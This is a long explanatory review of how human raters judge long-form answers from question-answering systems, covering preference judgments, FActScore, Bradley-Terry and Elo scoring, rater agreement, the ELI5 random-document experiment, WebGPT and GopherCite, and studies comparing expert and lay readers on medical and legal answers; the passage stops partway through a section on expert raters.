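# Surface Features in Human Evaluation of Long-Form Answers

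## What does rating a long answer involve?

Long-form question answering is the task of answering an open question, such as "Why do we have leap years?", with a paragraph or more of explanation. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) describes a system for this task as one that finds documents relevant to a question and composes a paragraph from them. Newer systems, which developers call deep research systems, search the web in many steps and return whole reports. Developers ask people to rate long answers so that they can compare systems and collect data to train the next one.

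Rating is easy when the answer is short and known in advance. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test whose questions each have only one indisputable answer. The grader needs no knowledge of the field to compare a system's reply with the stored answer and mark it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Even so, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found noisy and incorrect labels in the original set and published a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

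A long answer comes with no such key. Two good explanations of the same thing may not share a sentence, and a single explanation may be right in one line and wrong in the next. So researchers usually ask for a preference judgment, in which a rater reads a question and two answers and picks the better one, often with the option of a tie. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) give the usual argument for this method in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, which is that absolute marks are hard to give when no single correct answer exists, while comparing two things comes naturally to people and can bring out small differences. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) report in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* that the raters in most early studies were crowd workers, people recruited on an online task platform without regard to what they know about the question's field.

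### One judgment, step by step

Suppose the question is why the Moon always shows the same face to the Earth, and a rater has these two (invented) answers.

Answer A: "The Moon is tidally locked to the Earth, which means it turns once on its axis in the 27.3 days it takes to complete an orbit. It used to turn faster, but the Earth's gravity raised a bulge in the lunar rock, and the steady pull on that bulge slowed the spin until the two periods matched. As a result, observers on Earth can only ever see exactly half of the lunar surface."

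Answer B: "The Moon spins once for each trip round the Earth, so the same side stays towards us. It used to spin faster. Earth's gravity slowed it down. Lots of other moons do this too."

Answer A reads better and includes a technical term and a figure, but its last sentence is false. The Moon appears to rock because its orbit is slightly elliptical and its axis slightly tilted, so an observer can see about 59 percent of its surface over time. Everything in Answer B is true, but it leaves out how gravity slowed the Moon's rotation.

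To choose on the merits, the rater would first have to split each answer into claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) did this with biographies written by language models, dividing them into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. Responses of roughly 110 to 155 words contained 26 to 41 such facts on average. Sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A FActScore is the percentage of facts that are supported. By this measure, A scores 83 percent because five of its about six claims are true, and B scores 100 percent because all four of its claims are true.

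Checking comes next and takes most of the time. Min and colleagues paid fact-checkers $15 to $25 an hour, and each response cost $4, which works out to about 10 to 16 minutes of paid work. A language model had already done the first round of splitting, and the task was about as easy as checking gets, since the responses were biographies checked only against Wikipedia. *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates the method's assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, the source does not contradict itself, and every fact matters equally. Few questions about economics or medicine meet those conditions. Report-length answers take far more work to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that one report can contain hundreds of checkable statements, that a single hard one can take hours, and that attention declines over a session. They recruited PhD-level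 specialists, let them choose reports in their own fields, and hid among the claims some whose status the researchers already knew. Without assistance, the specialists judged 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly.

The rater then has to notice what an answer leaves out. A FActScore does not measure omissions, as Min and colleagues acknowledge, so a one-sentence answer could score 100. The guidelines in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large collection of preference judgments, define completeness as covering all the relevant information the question requires, and their procedure starts with identifying the main aspects an answer must cover. A rater who has never heard of tidal bulges cannot include them among those aspects and will not notice that B omits them.

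The rater still has to weigh the faults. A makes a false remark about how much of the Moon we can see but is otherwise sound, while B leaves out the mechanism. Someone who wants to understand the matter might reasonably choose A despite its error, but a teacher who plans to read the answer to a class might choose B.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, put most of this work into a written procedure. Raters read the question and the first answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked each claim for support and relevance. They did the same for the second answer, compared the two on several separate scales, and then gave a final rating. The instructions also ranked the criteria, with unsupported information first and coherence well below it, so a rater who followed them would lean towards B. Raters were asked whether a reliable reference or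 common knowledge backed a claim, not whether the claim was true, because Nakano and colleagues thought independent research too difficult and subjective. For most of the project, raters had to complete every step in only a tenth of the tasks; in the rest, everything but the final rating was optional.

A comparison took about ten minutes under this procedure. The domain experts hired by Xu and colleagues reported spending 15 to 30 minutes per question. Those in the study by Hwang and colleagues needed 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, or 90 minutes when they also had to judge relevance, coverage and citations separately. In *Style Over Substance*, by contrast, Wu and Aji (2023) made crowd workers wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice between two answers of 50 to 100 words. The wait was meant to make sure that they read the answers, which suggests that they might otherwise have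 rushed. Surface features are properties that a reader can see without checking any claim, such as length, layout, fluency, tone and the number of citations. Readers take them in within seconds, so a rater with little time or little knowledge of the subject will have formed a view of them long before finishing the first check.

### From choices to scores

One judgment ranks two answers. To rank many systems from thousands of judgments, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a single number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

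P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where people compare answers drawn from the scientific literature, fits the strengths by logistic regression, which chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, rest on the same curve but change after every game. For ratings RA and RB, the expected score of A is

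EA = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA) / 400))

and after the comparison the new rating is

RA′ = RA + K × (SA − EA)

where SA is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. K sets the size of the step, and Wu and Aji used 32. If two systems both stand at 1000, each expects 0.5, so the winner rises to 1016 and the loser drops to 984. A system at 1400 that beats one at 1000 gains only about 3 points, because it already had an expected score of 0.91. Since each update starts from the current ratings, the order of the games affects the result. Wu and Aji therefore repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders and averaged out the accident of sequence; the Bradley-Terry fit avoids the problem by taking all the votes at once. The best-known user of both methods is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type in a prompt, read the outputs of two models and vote. The paper *Chatbot Arena*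 (2024) announced the release of 100,000 votes, and by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) the site had collected more than 3 million.

Neither formula includes the reason for a vote. A vote for the fluent Moon answer raises its system's rating by the same amount whether the voter valued the explanation of the bulge, liked the prose, or knew about the 59 percent and chose the answer anyway.

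The same mathematics carries preferences into training. A reward model is a model trained on preference judgments to score answers. The one that Nakano and colleagues built takes a question and an answer with its references and returns one number, and the difference between two such numbers stands for the log-odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. This is Bradley-Terry again, with strengths attached to single answers instead of whole systems. For each recorded choice, training reduces the quantity

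loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(preferred))) ]

which is small when the preferred answer already has the much higher score r and large when the order is wrong. A tie counts as half a win for each side. Developers can then use the finished reward model in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust the language model step by step so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Or they leave the language model alone, have it write, say, 64 answers, and keep the one with the highest score.

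Nakano and colleagues trained their reward model only on the raters' final ratings, and merged "much better" with "better". They also tried using the raters' other annotations, but could not significantly improve the model's accuracy. So if a rater marked a claim as unsupported but still preferred the answer, the model was trained only on the preference.

### How far raters agree

With no answer key, the usual check on ratings is whether two people who see the same pair choose alike. Raw percentages flatter them, because two people who toss coins will also agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

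kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. If two raters agree on 70 percent of pairs and chance alone would give 50 percent, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Chance agreement depends on how often the raters pick each option. If both pick the first answer 80 percent of the time, they would agree by chance on 68 percent of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and 70 percent agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.06. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups.

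Agreement figures depend on how a study counts ties. Hwang and colleagues report that their experts agreed on 55.0 percent of pairs when cases where only one expert declared a tie counted as disagreements. With half credit for those cases, the figure for the same judgments rises to 82.9 percent. Nakano and colleagues also gave half credit, so their 73 percent does not mean that their raters agreed more than the experts did.

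Raters can also agree without being correct. If two raters both prefer the better prose and both miss the false sentence, they agree perfectly. Huang and colleagues saw something close to this in their pilot work, where a second rater from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first or settled on the same superficial judgment. This can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

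### Noticed, swayed, misled

Critics of human ratings often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that raters notice surface features. The second is that these features influence raters, so that changing an answer's length or tone changes their choice even when the content stays the same. The third and strongest is that the features mislead raters into preferring an answer that is worse by the standard they were supposed to apply.

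A rater who chooses the fluent Moon answer has certainly noticed its prose, and the prose may have decided her choice. This is an error only if the prose misled her. If she would switch to the plain answer after learning that the fluent one contains a falsehood, she was misled. If she would keep her choice because she thinks the explanation of the bulge matters more, she was not, and anyone who disagrees with her is disagreeing about priorities.

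The written reasons that Xu and colleagues collected from their raters are good evidence of what the raters noticed, but weaker evidence of what swayed them, since people do not always know what influenced their judgment. To test whether a feature sways raters, an experimenter has to vary it and hold the rest fixed. Showing that raters were misled also requires an independent standard, such as an error that researchers deliberately planted in an answer or a careful check by someone who knows the field.

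A surface feature can also be a fair cue to quality, or part of it. Nakano and colleagues asked about coherence because an explanation that nobody can follow has failed as an explanation. Length is a less clear cue. Wu and Aji found that both human and machine judges favoured longer answers. They expected this, because their criteria included "the level of detail", which tends to increase with length, but they still considered the preference arguably undesirable. A longer answer has more room to explain a mechanism that a shorter one leaves out, but it also contains more claims that could be false. In the biographies that Min and colleagues checked, facts later in a response were wrong markedly more often than those near the beginning.

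## What did the ELI5 benchmark reveal about human evaluation?

*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large collection of questions for research on long answers. It contains 272,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask questions such as why stale Oreos soften while stale bread hardens, and other users reply in simple language. Researchers still use these questions. For example, *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses 10,444 of them as training data. The human evaluations in this section date from 2019 to 2022, and most of the systems wrote far worse than current models, so the percentages would probably differ today.

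Fan and colleagues kept a question only if it had at least two more upvotes than downvotes and an answer with the same margin. They used the highest-voted answer as the reference. Reference answers average 130 words. For 63 percent of the questions, at least one other answer also qualified, so the reference is often not the only good answer.

To score a system, they measured how many words its answer shared with the reference, using a family of measures called ROUGE. The version that later leaderboards adopted, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of that sequence by the length of the system's answer gives the precision P, dividing it by the length of the reference gives the recall R, and the score combines them:

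ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "the Moon turns once in each orbit". The false sentence "the Moon never turns in its orbit" shares five words with the reference in the same order, so P and R are both 5/7 and it scores 71 out of 100. The true sentence "One lunar rotation takes a month" scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. Fan and colleagues knew the measure was crude. They thought it was useful for ranking similar models, but not for comparing a system that copies sentences from web pages with one that writes its own.

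The researchers also hired crowd workers, who rated fluency, judged whether answers were correct, and chose the better of two answers based on readability and accuracy. The workers who judged correctness did not have the web documents that the systems had used. When given an "I don't know" option, workers chose it only about 8 percent of the time, although the questions ranged from jellyfish to discrete mathematics.

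The crowd workers preferred the human answer to any system's answer at least 85.5 percent of the time. Between the two best systems, they preferred the one that wrote its own sentences to the one that copied them in 57 percent of comparisons. Yet when Fan and colleagues checked a smaller sample themselves, with access to the documents, they found only 19 percent of the written answers fully accurate, against 40 percent of the copied ones. The written answers were also more often relevant (84 percent against 68), and a rater might reasonably put relevance first, so the crowd workers' preference does not prove that they missed the inaccuracies.

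### The random-document experiment

By April 2021, a system built by Krishna and colleagues led the public ELI5 leaderboard. For each question, it retrieved seven paragraphs from Wikipedia and passed them to a language model, which wrote the answer. It had a ROUGE-L score of 23.2, compared with 17.4 for a competing system that also retrieved documents.

They then undermined their own result by showing that the score was a poor measure of quality. Repeating the question five times, without answering it, scored 20.0 on the validation questions (a set for testing systems during development), which beat two published systems. The longest human answer to each question scored 21.2 when compared with the other human answers, below the 24.4 of their own system.

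Their main experiment tested whether the system used its documents by replacing the retrieved paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia when it generated answers. A system that relied on its sources should have got worse, but ROUGE-L only fell from 24.42 to 24.20. They also asked volunteers which of two responses better answered the question, comparing the normal system with either the random-document version or the longest human answer. They ran both comparisons with p set to 0.6 and 0.9. This setting restricts the model at each word to the smallest group of likely candidates whose probabilities add up to p, so the lower value gives more predictable text.

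| Normal system compared with | p | Preferred normal system | Preferred the alternative | Tie | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-document version | 0.6 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 193 |
| Random-document version | 0.9 | 31% | 37% | 32% | 169 |
| Human answer | 0.6 | 14% | 68% | 18% | 203 |
| Human answer | 0.9 | 17% | 72% | 11% | 283 |

Across the two settings combined, raters cast 130 votes for the normal system and 127 for the version with random documents. Against human answers, the normal system lost 341 to 78. The raters could tell human answers from generated ones, so they were not choosing at random, but they saw almost no difference when the system used random documents instead of relevant ones.

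Raters did not need much knowledge to tell human answers from generated ones, however. In interviews, they said both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but one eventually wandered off topic. One generated answer, on why most boats are white, starts sensibly with cost and cleaning, but then mentions an "airbreathing function" useful to pirates and twice says that these are the reasons the writer knows of. A reader who knows nothing about boats can reject that answer, so the large margin for human answers is weak evidence that the same raters would catch a wrong fact in a well-organised paragraph.

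### Were the two versions equally good?

There is good evidence that taking away the documents did not make the answers worse, so the ratings do not show that raters fail to notice when an answer has lost its grounding. Krishna and colleagues measured the share of words in each answer that also appeared in the relevant paragraphs. It was 52.3 percent for the normal system and 51.2 percent for the version that was not given those paragraphs. When they counted only nouns and numbers that were absent from the question, the shares were 34.4 and 31.7 percent. Even on questions where the system had found a document that people had marked as the right one, ROUGE-L was no higher with the real documents than with random ones.

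The model could answer without using its documents because it had been trained on versions of most of the questions. Krishna and colleagues had crowd workers compare 300 validation questions with similar questions from the training data. For 81 percent of them, the training data contained the same question in different words.

In *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading*, Su, Li and colleagues (2022) made the same swap with their own system and got a different result. On MS MARCO, a set of questions that people had typed into Bing, the system's ROUGE-L score fell from 24.72 to 22.84. ROUGE-L is a poor measure of quality, as the repeated question showed, but the drop suggests that random documents can harm a system that reads what it retrieves.

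The better explanation of the near-tie is therefore that the two sets of answers were about equally good and the raters were right not to prefer either. The experiment is strong evidence about the system but weak evidence about the raters. They saw only finished answers, and their preferences may never reveal whether a system used its sources, so the control condition was needed to show that.

Neither ROUGE-L nor word overlap measures whether the two versions were equally accurate. Krishna and colleagues asked which answer was more factually correct, but at p = 0.6 they collected only 21 votes: 10 for the normal system, 2 for the random-document version and 9 for a tie. They warn against drawing conclusions from so few votes. At p = 0.9, with 82 votes, the random-document version was slightly ahead.

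### Two minutes a pair

The raters were 20 volunteers, not crowd workers, and most were graduate students in computer science. They were not domain experts for questions on history, politics or biology. They told Krishna and colleagues that the topics were often unfamiliar, which made it hard to judge whether an answer was correct. They could use search engines and were advised to stick to Wikipedia, but they thought domain experts would judge factual correctness better.

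The evaluators also complained about the length of the answers. They reported spending an average of two minutes on each pair, and found the task hardest when part of an answer was right and the rest contradicted or repeated it. The system's answers averaged 187 words at p = 0.6. Reading two answers of that length takes about a minute and a half at an ordinary pace, which leaves perhaps thirty seconds for thinking and looking things up.

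The instructions also told raters who were short of time to put relevance ahead of coherence and factual correctness. The votes in the table therefore show which answer raters thought dealt better with the question, and an answer can do that while containing errors. The raters seem to have judged these qualities separately. When they compared the system's answers at the two settings, they thought the answers at p = 0.6 dealt better with the question (41 percent to 30) but those at p = 0.9 were more coherent (50 percent to 27).

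### Giving raters evidence

When raters do not know enough to check an answer, a system can show them evidence for it. OpenAI and DeepMind each built such a system. Nakano and colleagues built WebGPT from the language model GPT-3. It uses a text-only web browser to search, open links and quote passages, then writes an answer from the quotes, which raters see as references.

Nakano and colleagues ran two comparisons on ELI5 questions. In the first, raters followed the long written procedure and compared WebGPT's answers with those of people who had used the same browser. They preferred WebGPT's answers 56 percent of the time, with ties counting half. The second compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers. Because Reddit answers rarely have citations, the researchers removed WebGPT's references, hired new raters, and gave them short instructions to look up any claim that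 was not obvious. These raters preferred WebGPT's answers 69 percent of the time. By the same measure, answers from Krishna and colleagues' system had been preferred 23 percent of the time.

WebGPT won by more when raters could not see its references, but the opponents differed as well, so the gap does not measure what the references did. Nakano and colleagues put more trust in the 56 percent. Checking facts without references often takes expertise, they argued, and short instructions leave it unclear what raters are rewarding. They added that many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort answers, which makes Reddit an easy opponent. Their main pool of raters was also unusual. It consisted of 56 contractors, most with a university degree, and the top five supplied about half of the data. Even these raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot, so the researchers did not directly test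 whether WebGPT produced fewer of them than GPT-3. (Other researchers later coded the comments these raters wrote, which the next section takes up.)

DeepMind's GopherCite backs each answer with a single verbatim quotation from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked paid raters whether an answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them the whole answer was true. Raters then chose between two answers. Before contractors could supply training data, they had to agree with the researchers' preferences on 85 percent of a test set.

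On 121 ELI5 questions, raters found 67 percent of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported. On 115 questions with short factual answers, the figure was 80 percent, close to the 83.5 percent for human answers. In direct comparisons with Reddit answers, GopherCite won only 43 percent of the time. This does not show that GopherCite is worse than WebGPT, because Menick and colleagues used different raters and a different procedure, and they compared it with a stronger set of human answers by keeping only Reddit answers that included a link and were neither very long nor very short. They also noticed that preferences often depended more on an answer's structure than on its content. One rater explained that it was sometimes hard to choose between answers that gave much the same information in different words, and choosing by structure is not a mistake if the content really is the same.

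Both teams asked raters whether a passage supported a claim rather than whether the claim was true, so that raters could compare the two instead of doing their own research. Nakano and colleagues also expected a clear procedure to improve agreement between raters. Menick and colleagues point out that a short quotation saves raters from searching a whole page.

A supported claim can still be false. Menick and colleagues measured the gap between support and truth by running GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and having raters judge the same answers in two ways. When raters saw the quotations, they marked 59.3 percent of the answers as plausible and supported. When they instead saw the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they marked 22.2 percent as truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives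 you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers were not literally true, but they marked them as supported even though they had been instructed not to do so for answers they knew to be false. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary questions, which aren't designed to elicit false answers.

A rater who sees only the passages that a system has selected also cannot know what the system left out. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that looks convincing until one learns that several others failed to replicate it. All of this concerns raters whose job was to compare claims with quotations. A later section covers how ordinary readers treat citations.

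### Agreement on fluency and on correctness

Su and colleagues measured rater agreement separately for fluency, relevance and factual correctness. Their raters, 15 researchers and students in computer science, scored answers from 1 to 3 on each quality. The questions came from MS MARCO because Wikipedia covers them better than it covers ELI5's questions. Three raters judged each answer and checked its factual statements against Wikipedia, other web pages and the reference answer. One comparison was between the full system and a strong rival, and two others were between simplified versions of the system, with 50 questions in each comparison. The table gives Fleiss' kappa for the raters' preferences between systems.

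| Comparison | Fluency | Relevance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system against rival | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| With and without the module that picks out evidence | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| With and without extra training on using documents | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Raters agreed most on fluency in all three comparisons, and that agreement hardly varied with the systems compared. They agreed moderately on correctness in the first comparison, where the full system was plainly more accurate and raters favoured it by 62 percent to 4. In the other two, the margins were much narrower and agreement on correctness was close to chance.

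Su and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the complicated facts in the answers. A simple lack of checking does not explain it, because these raters had looked things up. Kappa alone cannot show whether one rater missed an error that another caught, or whether both saw the same errors and weighed them differently. Either way, with only 50 questions per comparison, the raters' disagreements can easily hide a small improvement in accuracy, while an equally small improvement in fluency is more likely to be detected.

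## What do experts check that non-experts miss?

The raters in Su and colleagues' study looked facts up and still disagreed about correctness, but they were computer scientists judging questions on every kind of subject. Xu and colleagues instead hired 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history through Upwork, a site for freelancers. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and had done work in it, such as teaching. Thirty-five candidates took a paid trial, but 22 did not meet the requirements or did not want to continue, and chemistry, law and computing had only one expert each.

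The experts compared 140 pairs of answers, 20 in each field, and gave 260 judgments, because in four fields two or three people read the same pairs. In 75 pairs, one answer was a popular Reddit answer and the other was written by GPT-3. In the other 65, both answers came from Reddit and one had more upvotes. The questions were posted after GPT-3's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the replies. For each pair, the expert picked the better answer, noted whether the choice was difficult, and wrote a paragraph of reasons. The experts earned $3.25 a question and reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each. This comes to between $6.50 and $13 an hour, less than Min and colleagues paid people to check biographies against Wikipedia.

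The experts chose GPT-3's answer over the human one 61.8 percent of the time, averaged over the seven fields. Some single-field figures rest on very few judgments. In law, for example, GPT-3 won 90 percent of the comparisons, but those wins were nine choices by one person. It won only 24.4 percent in history, where the human answers averaged 356 words and the model's about 85.

### The reasons they gave

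Nakano and colleagues let WebGPT's raters, whom Xu and colleagues class as crowd workers, explain their choices in an optional comment. Xu and colleagues randomly sampled 50 of these comments and 50 of their own experts' reasons, all from comparisons between a model's answer and a human's. They noted which of nine qualities each reason mentioned and which decided the choice. The experts mentioned factuality in 36 of their 50 reasons, and the crowd workers in 20 of theirs. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' choices and 6 of the crowd workers'. Ease of understanding decided more choices than any other quality, and did so equally often in both groups.

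The two groups also checked facts differently. One crowd worker marked down a chemistry answer for calling pi bonds the weakest kind, because the attached source supported only the claim that they are weaker than sigma bonds. Careful reading can catch this kind of exaggeration without any knowledge of chemistry, but only when the attached documents cover the claim. An expert can also object to claims they don't cover.

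Conciseness and specificity decided more choices among the crowd workers than among the experts. The crowd workers liked direct, specific answers, even if these risked leaving something out. Length was not the surface feature that attracted them. One rejected an answer about austerity as "overly detailed". Another, comparing two explanations of why the solar system is flat, called the shorter one "overly brief and simplistic" and preferred the longer one as more detailed and coherent. If anything, the experts favored long answers more. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 68 percent of the experts' choices, but only 52 percent of the WebGPT raters' choices between human and model answers. Longer answers may have covered more of what the experts were looking for.

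The comparison has several weaknesses, some of which Xu and colleagues point out. The groups read different questions, answered by different models, and only the crowd workers had source documents. The experts also wrote more, averaging 174 words per reason against 46, so they had more room to mention any given quality. Most importantly, the experts' form asked whether each answer contained factual errors and whether it dealt with every part of the question. Experts had to quote and explain any error they found and, if possible, give a reference. Some of their 36 mentions of factuality are probably replies to that prompt. In samples of 50, a gap of 36 to 20 is too wide to attribute to chance, but a gap of 12 to 6 is not. Xu and colleagues conclude that experts are better judges of factuality, but they counted how often experts mentioned it, not how often the experts were right.

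### Blood clots and baldness

In one published example, the question was whether the body absorbs all blood clots, and how. A Reddit user with a clotting disorder answered that they take blood thinners to make clots dissolve faster. The expert rejected this answer because blood thinners stop clots from forming and growing but don't break them down, which the body does itself. Most readers would trust a patient to know what their own medicine does, and nothing in the answer's wording would make them suspicious.

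GPT-3's answer to the same question also has a flaw. It attributes the breakdown of clots to the body's "natural clotting mechanism", but clotting forms clots, and a separate process breaks them down. The expert's reason, as Xu and colleagues print it, does not mention this error.

The other question was why people go bald on top but keep the hair at the sides. GPT-3 gave two causes: follicles on top are more sensitive to the hormone DHT, and hair at the sides gets less sun and other exposure. The Reddit answer gave a single hypothesis, that a tight band of tissue over the skull, together with DHT, leads to inflammation. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it covered both hormonal and environmental causes, but added that both answers left out genetics, which causes most baldness. A non-expert could have noticed that one answer listed more causes, but not that both omitted the main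 one. Yet the expert also gave GPT-3 credit for mentioning the sun, which is not an established reason for this pattern of hair loss and may have made the answer look more complete than it was.

Experts do not always put accuracy first. One answer explained how a loudspeaker produces several frequencies at once by comparing sound to ocean waves. A physicist rejected it because sound waves are longitudinal and ocean waves are transverse (a simplification, since water near the surface moves roughly in circles). A second physicist preferred the same answer because the comparison made it easy to follow.

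### The same medical answers, two kinds of reader

A fairer test gives both groups the same answers. For *MedHalu*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 people with a degree in health or medicine and 30 without one, all in the UK. They had GPT-3.5 write answers to health questions, and for most of them told it to sound plausible but be incorrect. One of these answers listed cold air and dairy products as the causes of pneumonia. Each rater had two hours to judge 50 answers.

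About 74 percent of the answers in the full collection were faulty, so a rater could reach that accuracy by calling every answer faulty. This makes raw accuracy hard to interpret, so the table also gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty answers caught and the share of sound answers passed. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

| Source of the questions | Accuracy, experts | Accuracy, lay raters | Balanced, experts | Balanced, lay raters |
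|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA (written by medical experts) | 81% | 67% | 84% | 75% |
| MedicationQA (consumers' questions about drugs) | 73% | 58% | 73% | 61% |
| LiveQA (letters from the public) | 59% | 51% | 58% | 54% |

The experts did better on all three sets, but their lead varied with the questions. LiveQA consists of questions that people sent to the US National Library of Medicine. These questions average 42 words, against seven or eight in the other sets, and come closest to how a worried person writes. The experts barely beat guessing on them. They told Agarwal and colleagues that they had relied on what they knew and on trusted sites such as UpToDate and the NHS, but two hours for 50 answers is less than two and a half minutes each, which leaves little time to look things up.

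The labels may also have lowered both groups' scores. Agarwal and colleagues counted evasive and self-contradictory answers as faulty, as well as false ones. One answer they labeled faulty is only a warning to be careful because hydrogen peroxide can do damage, and a sensible rater might accept it. They also report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the intended labels. Kappa cannot exceed raw agreement, so this figure cannot describe the judgments in the table.

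### Do people trust bad medical answers as much as doctors' answers?

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate. The researchers then showed lay readers a mix of doctors' answers, GPT-3 answers judged accurate and GPT-3 answers judged inaccurate, without naming the source. The results below come from 96 readers, each of whom saw ten answers. The last four rows use a scale from 1 to 5.

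| | Doctors | GPT-3, accurate | GPT-3, inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rated the inaccurate answers at least as highly as the doctors' on every measure, although only the difference in understanding was statistically significant. Clarity might explain this, since the doctors seem to have typed quickly, and one reply about taping fingers is a run-on paragraph full of misspellings. Length does not explain the ratings, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words.

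The study's title makes a stronger claim than its evidence supports. An answer was classed as inaccurate if its four scores added up to 9 or less out of 12, which could happen if three physicians said "maybe" and one said "yes". These physicians also appear to have known that the answers came from an AI, which seems to have affected their ratings. When three of them also rated the doctors' answers, they scored the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference on any of the three. So lay readers who rated GPT-3 about as highly as doctors were close to the physicians who did not know the source. The 87 percent is still worrying, because it means that readers accepted nearly all the answers that physicians had doubts about. However, GPT-3 is an old model, and these answers were much shorter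 than most long-form answers.

### Advice from lawyers and from ChatGPT

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison in *Objection Overruled!* with 18 questions on UK traffic, planning and property law. ChatGPT answered every question, and three specialist lawyers each answered those in their own area. Lay people then rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. With the source hidden, ChatGPT's answers averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. In a second group, the averages were 7.08 for ChatGPT and 6.82 for the lawyers. When the researchers named the source, the difference was no longer significant.

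In the study by Schneiders and colleagues, the answers readers preferred were shorter, averaging 124 words against 170, and harder to read by a measure based on sentence length and long words. GPT-3's medical answers had been easier to understand than the doctors', so a preference for simple prose cannot explain both results. The researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they did not test this.

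They also did not check whether the advice was correct, but their examples show what a lay reader could easily miss. One person asked about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted the name and said that the section forbids obstructing the road. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which deals with orders covering particular roads. Another person wanted help because the council had refused permission for a metal fence. ChatGPT recommended complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. In both cases the lawyer questioned an assumption made by the person asking, which a reader who shares that assumption has no reason to do.

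Legal experts can also prefer AI answers to human ones, so a preference for AI text does not by itself show that a rater lacks legal knowledge or has been fooled. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, a 2026 study led by Julian Nyarko, sixteen American law professors wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind that students ask in a contracts course. They also judged 2,918 comparisons of short answers without knowing who had written each one. The professors preferred the AI answers about 75 percent of the time. Those answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. The professors flagged 3.5 percent of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.1 percent of their colleagues' answers.

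Ryan and Hardie, in *ChatGPT, I Have a Legal Question?*, did find significant errors when they examined AI tools' replies to common legal problems. The two results are compatible because an answer with a mistake can still be better than what a busy colleague wrote, and an expert choosing between two answers has a different task from one looking for errors.

### Experts outside their field, and in a hurry

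*ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how much it matters whether an expert's field matches the topic. It repeated a 2022 study of factuality ratings. The material was 300 definitions of scientific terms written by three language systems. Raters, who could search the internet, said whether each definition contained an error and, if so, rated its seriousness from 1 to 4. Errors could be subtle. The instructions gave the example "Acanthoma is a type of skin cancer", which is false because an acanthoma is benign.

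Florescu and colleagues used two psychology PhD students as their main raters, then gave the medical definitions to two medical students and the physics definitions to a physics student and a professional physicist. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa.

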